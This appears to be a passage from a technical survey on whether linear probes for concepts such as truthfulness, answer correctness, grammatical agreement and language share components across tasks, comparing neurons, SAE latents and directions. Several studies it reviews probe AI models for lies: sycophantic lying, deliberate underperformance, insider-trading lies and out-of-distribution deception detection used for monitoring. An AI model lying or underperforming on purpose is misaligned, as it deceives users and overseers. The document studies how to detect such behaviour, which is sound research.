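| Stammer and colleagues | Text: sentence roles | 5 | 100 | 0.0 |
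| Stammer and colleagues | Images: ten common classes | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Stammer and colleagues | Images: flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Stammer and colleagues | Images: skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Images: bird species | 200 | 278 | −3.0 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Images: skin lesions | 7 | 73 | −5.2 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Images: ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,648 | −4.0 |

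The last three rows are for classifiers sparse enough that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of a class's score. If each of the 200 bird species uses five of the 278 concepts, the average concept is used for at least 3.6 species. The same calculation gives 1.9 classes per concept on ImageNet, while the skin lesion classes don't need to share any concepts. In one ImageNet example, modems and radios both use concepts for ports, switches and antennas, while indicator lights suggest a modem and control knobs suggest a radio.

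The number of components in the pool depends heavily on the method. Both groups used the same seven kinds of skin lesion, but one ended up with 447 components and the other with 73. The group with 73 also used a different underlying model and lost more accuracy.

A randomly chosen pool can also work. When Stammer and colleagues selected latents at random instead of by score, about 231 were enough to beat the teacher by 1.0 point on flowers, nearly the same margin as with the 166 selected by score. But on skin lesions, a random pool of similar size to the selected one lost 11.7 points. The flower result may be partly due to the dictionary, which the researchers had already fine-tuned to preserve the information the teacher uses. With the original dictionary, even selection by score required 404 latents for flowers and lost 1.9 points. The success of a random pool is not evidence that the classes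 share particular components.

De Santis and colleagues discuss a similar problem called leakage, where concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. They cite earlier studies which found that a dense classifier can recover the original accuracy from meaningless concepts once there are about half as many concepts as entries in the activation vector. Their own pools exceed this level for birds (278 concepts, 512 entries) and ImageNet (2,648 concepts, 2,048 entries), so the limit of about five concepts per decision is essential. On the bird images, real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts contributed, but the two performed similarly from about ten concepts onwards.

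Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, build the sharing into the dictionary itself. Their SAE reads image embeddings and has 16,384 latents. While learning them, it also learns a table A with a row for each latent and a column for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An entry A_jc near 1 assigns latent j to class c. The researchers fix the average number of classes per latent at 40, and training decides which latents get more than that and which become specialists. The score of a class is roughly the share of an image's active latents that belong to it:

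score_c = (1/K) Σ A_jc, summed over the K active latents

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a high score for the correct class relative to the others, so the latents and their assignments adapt to each other. Three versions of the method classified between 75.0% and 79.9% of test images correctly from these scores alone. An ordinary SAE with assignments computed afterwards reached 76.0%, which means much of this structure exists without the extra training. The extra training also made reconstruction worse. The first version explained 93% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 97% for an SAE with the same sparsity rule and no class labels. The version with the highest classification accuracy explained only 86%.

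In Stępień and colleagues' work, classes share latents extensively, but together they still use all 16,384. With 40 classes per latent, the average class has about 655 latents. The figure of 40 was a setting, so it doesn't measure how much sharing the image model itself does.

In all three methods, the classes exclude each other, which encourages sharing, as in the earlier experiments on handwritten digits. Classes of the same kind also tend to have parts in common, such as wings and beaks. The pools of De Santis and colleagues suggest that the union grows faster when concepts have less in common. ImageNet, which covers everything from animals to household objects, has five times as many classes as the bird dataset but a pool 9.5 times as large. The comparison is rough because the two pools come from different models and SAEs of different sizes.

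## The case that each concept or task needs its own components

Shared feature pools seem to grow faster when concepts have less in common. If the concepts had nothing in common, each probe would need its own components.

SAEs are designed to produce this kind of separation. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, explain that allowing only a few latents to be active at once pushes each latent towards a single meaning. In an ideal dictionary, one latent would mean "past tense" and another "Arabic text". Each probe would need one latent that no other probe used, so a hundred concepts would need a hundred latents. The disentanglement test in SAEBench gives higher scores to dictionaries that separate concepts in this way.

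Sparsity can also separate concepts that have parts in common. Suppose "female" and "soccer player" lie on perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing them with two latents incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent for the combination, pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of √2 and incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the combination is common and the dictionary has room, training may therefore produce a latent for it. A probe for female soccer players would then use that latent instead of the reusable ones for "female" and "soccer player".

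A similar argument applies to neurons and directions, because people sometimes use one name for several different things. A model answers a trivia question by recalling a fact and a word problem by working through steps. Signs of an error could therefore appear in different neurons or directions for the two tasks, even if we call the probes for both "correctness probes".

### Correctness probes for seven datasets

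*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Three models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini) answered questions from seven datasets, and a language model labelled the answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, and TriviaQA and SQuAD also provide a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP simple arithmetic, and GSM8K longer mathematical word problems.

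For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic probe with a squared penalty. The main results use h, which has 3,584 entries, from Qwen's last layer at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for the token before it, for a layer three quarters of the way through the model, and for the other two models.

Probes transferred well between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all depend largely on recalling facts. Most other pairs transferred poorly, and the biology and mathematics probes were the most isolated.

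The weight vectors show a similar pattern. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Pairs with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The reported p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ matches the value expected from 42 independent points, one for each ordered pair of datasets. But the cosine is the same in both directions, and each dataset appears in 12 of the 42 points, so the evidence for this link is weaker than the p-value suggests.

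"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in absolute value. (Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the chance level for trained probes is probably higher.)

The angle between two probes doesn't show whether they use the same components. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on the same two neurons are perpendicular, although their supports (the components with nonzero weights) are identical. Sparse probes are more informative about this. Azizian and colleagues trained a second set of probes with an L1 penalty, which were about as accurate as the dense ones. Their supports overlapped by more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but by less than 15% for most pairs of datasets. Probes again transferred between the datasets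 with more overlap.

With overlaps this low, seven probes for what people call one concept would together need about four to six times as many neurons as one probe. If each probe used k neurons and every pair shared 15% of them, the union would range from 3.85k neurons, if the shared neurons differed from pair to pair, to 6.1k, if they were the same for all seven.

### What 15% should be compared with

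Interpreting these overlaps requires knowing how much two probes for the same task would share. Azizian and colleagues don't report this, even for probes trained on different samples of one dataset. They average many of their results over five runs but don't explain what differs between runs.

That ceiling may be far below 100%, because the lasso's choice among strongly correlated neurons is close to arbitrary. If every useful neuron had one near-copy and each probe picked one of the two at random, two probes for the same task would share only half of their neurons on average. With three near-copies, they would share a quarter. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions share over 30% of their neurons, so the ceiling for those two datasets is presumably at least that high. An overlap of 15% could therefore be anywhere from less than a sixth to half of the achievable maximum.

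The chance level is 2.8% if each probe keeps 100 of the 3,584 neurons and 15% if each keeps 540.

### Probes trained on several tasks

Training on a single dataset may not fully explain why the probes fail to transfer. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh. Whichever dataset they left out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset. Training on more datasets may help, since Liu and colleagues' probes, trained on 41, transferred partly to unseen tasks.

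The next experiment tried to rebuild the probe for each dataset from the other six. The researchers fixed the weight vectors θ₁ to θ₆ of the other probes and trained a probe of the form

w = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

on the target dataset, so that only the six multipliers and the constant could change. These probes also did worse than ordinary ones, which Azizian and colleagues regard as direct evidence of orthogonality. But the test is demanding. It allows six adjustable weights instead of 3,584, and the six vectors contain errors from their own training. It would also fail if the tasks used the same neurons with different weights, so it doesn't show that the supports are separate.

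Azizian and colleagues then trained one probe on all seven datasets and compared it with the sum of the seven separate weight vectors. The two performed about equally well, slightly below the task-specific probes. The researchers argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other in the sum. However, if all seven probes were identical, their sum would be seven times the same vector and would rank answers in the same order as each probe. Only opposing directions cancel, so the result fits both perpendicular and identical probes.

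The small loss from joint training is useful for monitoring, since one dense probe can serve all seven tasks if it has training data from each. The feature set can still be large, because summing probes that share no neurons gives a probe that needs all of their neurons.

A more flexible probe didn't transfer any better. Azizian and colleagues built a mixture of 16 "expert" probes, each a small two-layer network, with a gate that selects the experts for each activation vector. They trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It only matched linear probes trained on the same six datasets, even when they chose its settings using the test task. So the probes' linear form is probably not what prevents transfer.

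Finally, they tried to make an unreliable probe safer by changing its threshold. Conformal prediction uses held-out answers to set a threshold that should limit how many wrong answers the probe accepts as correct, in this case to 30%. The table shows the results on tasks the probe wasn't trained on.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
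|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the last method stayed below 30% at the 80th percentile, and it accepted only a quarter of the correct answers.

### Separate concepts or separate datasets

The seven datasets differ in topic, format and what makes an answer correct. When Azizian and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions, most datasets formed distinct clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary. A probe trained within one cluster may learn cues that only work there. For instance, if a model is bad at questions about enzymes, a probe can predict wrong answers in a biology dataset by detecting that topic. Such a probe would have its own components and transfer badly, but a shared direction for correctness could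 still exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about poor transfer in general.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how strong wording cues can be. It re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. A classifier that uses only the wording gets 0% right on the second set, because the cues it learned from the first set are reversed. The original probes scored 7% in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B, so the smaller model's probe did little better than the wording-only classifier.

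Even datasets for the same task can require different probes. Within medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a change of corpus hurt probe performance more than a change of writing style or medical specialty. This happened even between two collections of exam questions. Some of the boundaries between tasks that Azizian and colleagues found could therefore be boundaries between datasets.

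In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) avoided some of these differences by using statements in fixed formats. They took simple statements about the locations of cities from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and added their own counting statements and arithmetic equations. They trained dense probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones. In one experiment, they presented the same statements with and without a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the probes for the two versions were almost perpendicular even though the statements and labels were identical, so perpendicular probes are weak evidence that two tasks involve different concepts.

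Poulis and colleagues' other results are mixed. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation transferred to simple factual statements with an AUROC of 0.96, so mathematics and recall aren't always separate. Azizian and colleagues' probes classified the model's own answers instead of given statements, which could explain the difference. But a probe trained on counting cities in lists of two reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. This looks like a case for separate probes, although Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer.

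Whether negated statements seem to need their own probe also depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10 they seem to, because probes trained on plain statements misclassified nearly all of the negated versions. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both.

### Agreement neurons

Grammar allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can write sentences from one template and translate them. The 2022 study *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* did this for subject-verb agreement in English and several other European languages. For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", it computed the ratio

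y = p(observe) / p(observes)

It then set a single neuron to the activation it would have had if the prompt had begun with "The doctors", left the other neurons as they were, and measured the relative change in y. The 30 neurons with the largest average effect formed the set for each language and construction.

The overlap between languages was significant for every construction in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, but mostly not significant in multilingual BERT. Even in XGLM, different languages shared far fewer neurons than different constructions in the same language did, and the researchers concluded that most agreement neurons were language-specific. Most of the languages were closely related, and such languages should be the most likely to share neurons.

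A statistically significant overlap can be very small. Two random sets of 30 from XGLM's 25,600 neurons share at least one neuron only 3.5% of the time, so a single shared neuron would pass an ordinary 5% test. But the top 30 are only about 0.1% of the neurons, and comparing them would miss neurons with weaker effects, many of which the languages could share. For simple sentences, the effect on agreement peaked when the researchers changed 16.5% of XGLM's neurons at once in English and 24% in French.

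Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used larger sets and measured the ceiling, which was not measured for the correctness probes. They tested seven models with up to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they ranked activation vector entries from all layers by how much more strongly they responded to grammatical than to ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1%.

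| Sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same phenomenon, separate halves of the data | 63–95% |
| Two phenomena within subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Phenomena from different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other phenomena | 6–8% |
| Agreement in English and in Russian (Gemma only) | 10% |
| Agreement in English and in Chinese (Gemma only) | 2% |
| Chance | 1% |

The selection is stable for each phenomenon, so unstable selection can't explain the low overlaps between phenomena. In some categories, such as quantifiers, even phenomena of the same category had little in common. No neuron was in the sets for all 67 phenomena in any model, though one neuron in Gemma was in 52. This is better evidence for separate components than the correctness probes provide, because it includes both a ceiling and a chance level. (The ceiling doesn't carry over to L1 probes, which tend to drop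 near-copies that a ranking would keep.)

The same data are also evidence against a strict version of this view. Agreement shares several times more neurons with other phenomena than expected by chance. For subject-verb agreement in Gemma, the neuron overlap between pairs of languages ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech, and it was higher for languages with more similar grammar.

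Stable neurons aren't always important. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. But the average varied by model, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

### Language-specific latents

Single neurons often respond to several things, so some overlap between sets of neurons may be accidental. SAE latents should separate concepts better. Andrylie and colleagues looked for latents specific to one of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, using SAEs with 131,072 latents for each of its 16 layers.

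For each latent, they measured p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which it is active. They divided these rates by their sum to get p′_k and computed the entropy

−Σ p′_k ln p′_k

This is zero if the latent is active in only one language and 2.71 if it is equally active in all 15. To find latents that track a language as a whole, they kept those active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts for at least one language. They assigned each latent to every language in which its activation rate was at least half its highest rate, and counted it as language-specific if that was exactly one language.

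Out of about two million latents, 540 were identified as language-specific and 503 as shared by two or more languages. The language-specific latents were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

A latent "specific" to one language can also be active on others. A latent active on 40% of German tokens and 15% of English tokens would count as German, because 15% is less than half of 40%. One "Japanese" latent also responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. The latents still track their languages. Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting how many latents of each language were active, and this worked only slightly less well than fastText's language classifier. Suppressing the latents for one language mainly hurt the model's predictions in that language.

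The fifteen language detectors have no latents in common because the method discards shared latents before counting. The labels are also mutually exclusive, and a latent that is active in every language can't help distinguish the languages. Detecting German and detecting French therefore require different latents, but the two languages could still share a latent for past tense, as Brinkmann and colleagues' results suggest they often do.

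## The case that general and specific components coexist

A single concept could have both general and specific components, just as two languages can have their own latents and still share one for past tense. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose this for truthfulness, with some directions separating true from false in every domain, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail elsewhere even if a general direction exists. This would make Liu and colleagues' partly universal probes compatible with Azizian and colleagues' task-specific ones.

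### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of statements: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them false. The ethical data come from an existing benchmark, in which a user describes an action and the reply calls it wrong or not wrong.

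The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science or mathematics question. A user who claimed expertise then asked the same question and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, its reply counted as a lie. In the honest counterpart, the user suggested the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expected false statements, so the researchers labeled the true statements as lies. Three existing benchmarks cover lies about insider trading, deliberate underperformance, and lies told in a role.

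For each of the ten datasets, the researchers trained a dense logistic probe on layer 33, using the activation vector averaged over the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five truth types also transferred well to each other (0.99 from definitional to empirical) and to some of the benchmarks, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of unusual lies. In the other direction, the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

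An AUROC of 0.28 is evidence of some sharing, because reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.72. The sign is reversed because true statements are labeled as lies in one dataset and as honest in the others. A joint penalty doesn't depend on sign, so it could still select the same components for both kinds of dataset.

A probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each dataset as the best single-domain probe. The researchers conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain often fails to find them.

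The layer and type of probe were chosen for good transfer among the five truth types, which somewhat favours sharing. The amount of sharing also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 after its training as an assistant. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

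Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that transfer also varies with the model's ability. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The capacity argument predicts the opposite, with more reuse in small models. The prompt also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to factual statements when the model was prompted to judge whether the statements were true.

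### Disjoint supports can carry the same signal

Azizian and colleagues' sparse probes had few neurons in common, but this could happen even if general directions exist. Several neurons may carry nearly the same signal, with sampling noise determining which one a probe selects.

Suppose components 1 and 2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. They are equally good for tasks A and B, but their correlations with the labels differ slightly in each sample, typically by about 0.02 with 100 labels. For simplicity, the probes in the table use squared error.

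| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of component 1 with the label | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of component 2 with the label | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Weights from separate lassos, λ = 0.2 | (0.33, 0) | (0, 0.32) |
| Weights from the L2,1 penalty, λ = 0.3 | (0.31, 0) | (0.30, 0) |

In task A, the lasso gives component 1 a weight of 0.53 − 0.2 = 0.33. This leaves component 2 with a correlation of 0.50 − 0.98 × 0.33 ≈ 0.18 with the unexplained part of the label. That is less than λ, so the lasso leaves component 2 out. In task B, it selects component 2 and leaves out component 1. The two probes share no components, although their outputs have a correlation of 0.98. The joint penalty adds up the evidence from both tasks and selects component 1 for both.

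Activation vectors probably contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that their data vary along fewer than 200 effective dimensions, although each vector has 8,192 entries. But nobody seems to have tested how much of the low overlap between correctness probes comes from redundancy.

### Comparing probes by their outputs

The cosine between two weight vectors has a similar problem. It treats all directions in activation space alike, including those in which the activations hardly vary and which therefore have little effect on a probe's output. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this with Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

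cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √( w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B )

This is simply the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data.

Two probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of (0.01 − 1)/(0.01 + 1) = −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 10,000 and 1, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = +0.98. The first coordinate dominates both outputs despite its small weight, so the probes rank almost all inputs alike. In the redundancy example above, the separate probes have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.98.

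Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis cosine and the ordinary cosine with each probe's AUROC on the other datasets. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were near zero, even for pairs of datasets with excellent transfer.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the result holds across three models and 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The R² was at least 0.93 in every condition for the Mahalanobis cosine, but ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. When they used only the variance of each coordinate and ignored the correlations between coordinates, the R² on the truthfulness data fell from 0.98 to 0.44. These correlations therefore matter a great deal,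 and a comparison of supports ignores them too.

They also explain why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average outputs for the two classes of the test data, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are balanced, the outputs are normally distributed, and a probe trained on the test domain separates the classes very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

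cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45. At s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten in much the same way as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore largely another measure of how well a probe transfers. It requires labelled data from the target domain, and an R² of 0.98 isn't independent evidence that two domains share a direction. Most of Azizian and colleagues' correctness probes transferred badly, so their Mahalanobis cosines would probably be low too.

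The measure does undermine the inference that two directions are separate because their ordinary cosine is low. For example, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares correctness directions from three benchmarks in five models and finds no ordinary cosine above 0.31. This result alone is weak evidence about whether the benchmarks share a signal.

### A common direction or a sum

The success of the probe trained on all ten datasets does not prove that a common component exists. As with Liu and colleagues' probe, training may have found a shared direction or added up a separate direction for each domain. Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of their task-specific probes worked about as well as their jointly trained probe.

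Transfer between pairs of the five truth types is better evidence. A probe trained only on definitional statements can't contain a direction learned from empirical ones, yet it separates true from false empirical statements almost perfectly. The two types must share either a truth signal or some other cue. Gemini-3-Pro wrote both datasets and made some statements false by adding "not", so a probe could benefit from detecting that word. However, the ethical data and the benchmarks come from other sources, so this cue can't explain all of the transfer.

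Probes trained on other domains mostly fail on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so the case for a direction that covers them depends on joint training. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the universal directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, which could explain why the universal directions steer the model less effectively.

### Removing directions one at a time

To find general and specific directions explicitly, the researchers adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020) for removing a concept from activation vectors. It trains a linear classifier with weights w, removes its direction from every vector,

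h ← h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

and trains a new classifier on the result. This continues until classifiers can no longer read the concept, because several directions may each carry part of it. Stratified INLP applies this procedure to progressively smaller groups of domains:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, remove its direction and repeat. Five rounds give five mutually perpendicular general directions.
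2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share a readable signal. This gives three directions for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then six more for the same group without logical truth.
3. Train on one domain at a time and extract four further directions for each.

(These counts come from the main text, and the appendix gives a total of 21 or 22 shared directions instead of 14.)

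The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. The domain-specific directions were accurate on their own domains but mostly near chance elsewhere.

Poor transfer in the last step is partly a result of the procedure, because the earlier steps remove whatever the domains share. The high accuracy within each domain is more informative. It means the domains also contain signals of their own, although these could be quirks of a dataset rather than separate representations of truth.

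The five general directions don't show whether the joint probe is a sum, because INLP can find more than one "general" direction even when the tasks have no components in common. For example, the class means might differ by 10 in components 1 and 2 for task A, and by 10 in components 3 and 4 for task B. Suppose all components are uncorrelated within each class, and the variance is 1 for components 1 and 3 and 4 for the other two. The best linear classifier for both tasks weights each component by its difference in means divided by its variance, so its weights are proportional to (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25). Its AUROC is almost 1 on both tasks. After INLP removes this direction, the next classifier has weights proportional to (−0.25, 1, −0.25, 1) and an AUROC of 0.97 on both.

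The same could happen with five directions if each domain has at least five of its own. This is plausible because the researchers found four more in every domain after removing the shared ones. A better test would extract the general directions from all but one domain and then check whether those directions work on the held-out domain.

INLP can also make one signal look like several. In task A alone, the class means differ along a single line, (1, 1), and after removing that line a linear classifier could not tell the classes apart. INLP still needs two rounds, because the classifier gives the less noisy component more weight, so its direction differs from (1, 1). In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference in means worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The number of directions INLP extracts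 is therefore a poor estimate of the number of components.

### Erasing one truth type

The other erasure experiment uses *LEACE* (2023), a method that makes the smallest possible change to the activation vectors, in terms of average squared distance, that leaves them uncorrelated with a label. For a yes-or-no label, let δ be the difference between the two class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is

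h′ = h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

The probe w estimates how far h lies towards one class, and the edit moves h back by that amount along the line between the class means. The two classes then have the same mean, so no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

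Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues erased one of the five truth types at a time and retrained the probes for all domains on the edited vectors. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, while the probes for the other domains still worked on their own data. But some of these probes no longer transferred to other unerased domains where they had worked before.

These losses are the best evidence in the study against separate directions. Suppose a probe trained on type A works on type B until the researchers erase type C. Its transfer depended on something that C also uses, and because the probe was trained on only one dataset, it isn't a sum of separate directions. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers retrained the probe after the edit. The new probe may rely on a signal specific to A while another direction that works for both A and B remains. By the researchers' own argument,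 failed transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

The other probes still work on their own data, which is weaker evidence. It rules out the possibility that a single direction shared by all the types is the only source of information about truth. But a small remaining signal can be enough when a concept is very easy to read. If the class means are eight standard deviations apart, a probe can lose 60% of that gap and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

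To summarise the pattern, the researchers assumed that every group of domains has its own shared subspace with an unknown capacity. In their model, a probe's AUROC on another domain exceeds chance by the sum of its reliance on all subspaces that include both domains, and erasing a domain removes every subspace that includes it. They then looked for a small set of capacities that would reproduce the observed transfer before and after erasure. In the fit, subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most capacity, rather than a single general subspace or several specific ones.

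This fits the idea of a spectrum, but the method favours broad sharing. Its L1 penalty counts each subspace once, however many domains use it. If six domains all transfer to each other, one common subspace incurs a much smaller penalty than 15 separate subspaces, one for each pair. The model also assumes that erasing a type removes everything it shares with other types, whereas LEACE removes only one direction.

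### Tests that would separate the explanations

Three further measurements would help to distinguish common components from separate ones, as well as from a mixture of both.

| Measurement | Common components | Separate components | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between tasks | As high as between two samples of one task | Near chance | In between |
| Joint selection of a fixed number of components | All tasks stay accurate as more tasks join | Accuracy falls as more tasks join | Some tasks lose accuracy |
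| Transfer to a task left out of training | About as good as a probe trained on that task | Near chance | Above chance, but worse than a probe trained on that task |

Training sparse probes on different samples of the same task would provide a ceiling for overlap, which the correctness probes lack. For example, suppose two tasks share 15% of their neurons and chance overlap is 3%. If samples of the same task share 30%, the overlap between the two tasks is 44% of the way from chance to the ceiling ((15 − 3)/(30 − 3)). If samples of the same task share 80%, it is only 16% of the way.

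Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made this comparison for directions, using three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems that lack information, questions about passages that lack information, and questions whose answer nobody knows. Directions from two halves of the same dataset were already 14° to 29° apart. In all six models, the direction for questions whose answer nobody knows was further from the other two than those were from each other. However, this extra distance disappeared or reversed after they adjusted for the covariance of the activations, and no model still had a statistically clear gap.

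Wording also complicated the results, because the answerable questions in this part of the data came from different sources than the unanswerable ones. A classifier using only word frequencies separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that wording predicts, transfer to mathematics problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They regard whether a separate direction exists as unresolved.

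Researchers could use a joint penalty to choose, say, 50 neurons for all tasks, then refit each task's probe on those neurons. If separately trained probes overlap little because they pick different near-copies of the same neurons, one neuron from each group of copies should serve every task. If the tasks need different neurons, some probes will lose accuracy unless the set grows. The dirty model could then show which tasks need private components.

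*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) comes close to this test. The study trained a deception probe on one source and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where its AUROC was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. It then limited the activations to 100 principal components and trained a new probe on each kind, which raised the scores to 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. A common set of components was therefore enough for all three kinds, even though the original probe's weights transferred poorly. This doesn't show that a much smaller set would be enough, or that the probes would use the same parts of it.

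The most direct way to test whether a joint probe is only a sum of separate directions is to train it on all but one task and test it on the task left out. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues don't report a probe trained on nine of their domains and tested on the tenth. This test would be most useful for sycophantic lying, where transfer from single domains is poor. Existing results on other data favour a mixture of general and specific components. Liu and colleagues' probes worked moderately well on unseen tasks, while Azizian and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy on the dataset left out of training.

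A common direction may also need a different threshold for each task. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on all but one kind of data. In the two models they examined closely, the probes ranked the unseen questions better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. But with the threshold from training, they flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems as unanswerable and none of the questions about passages from SQuAD. A monitor that shared components across tasks would therefore still need labelled examples from each new task, if only to set the constant b.

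## How the choice between neurons, latents and directions changes the answer

The evidence so far mixes three kinds of component. Stańczak and colleagues counted neurons, Brinkmann and colleagues counted SAE latents, and Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared directions. These measures can give different results for the same probes.

### The same probes in two coordinate systems

In Shi and colleagues' rotation example, the number of neurons a probe needs depends on the coordinates. The union support and overlap of several probes also depend on them. For an activation vector with two entries, probes A and B, with weights (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0), both use only the first neuron. Rotating the activations and weights together by 45° leaves every output w·h unchanged, but both probes then need both neurons. Probes C and D, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), share no neurons before the rotation and both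 neurons after it.

| Probes | Weights | Union support | Overlap | L2,1 penalty (λ = 1) | Rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 100% | 1.12 | 1 |
| A and B, rotated | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.35, −0.35) | 2 | 100% | 1.58 | 1 |
| C and D | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| C and D, rotated | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |

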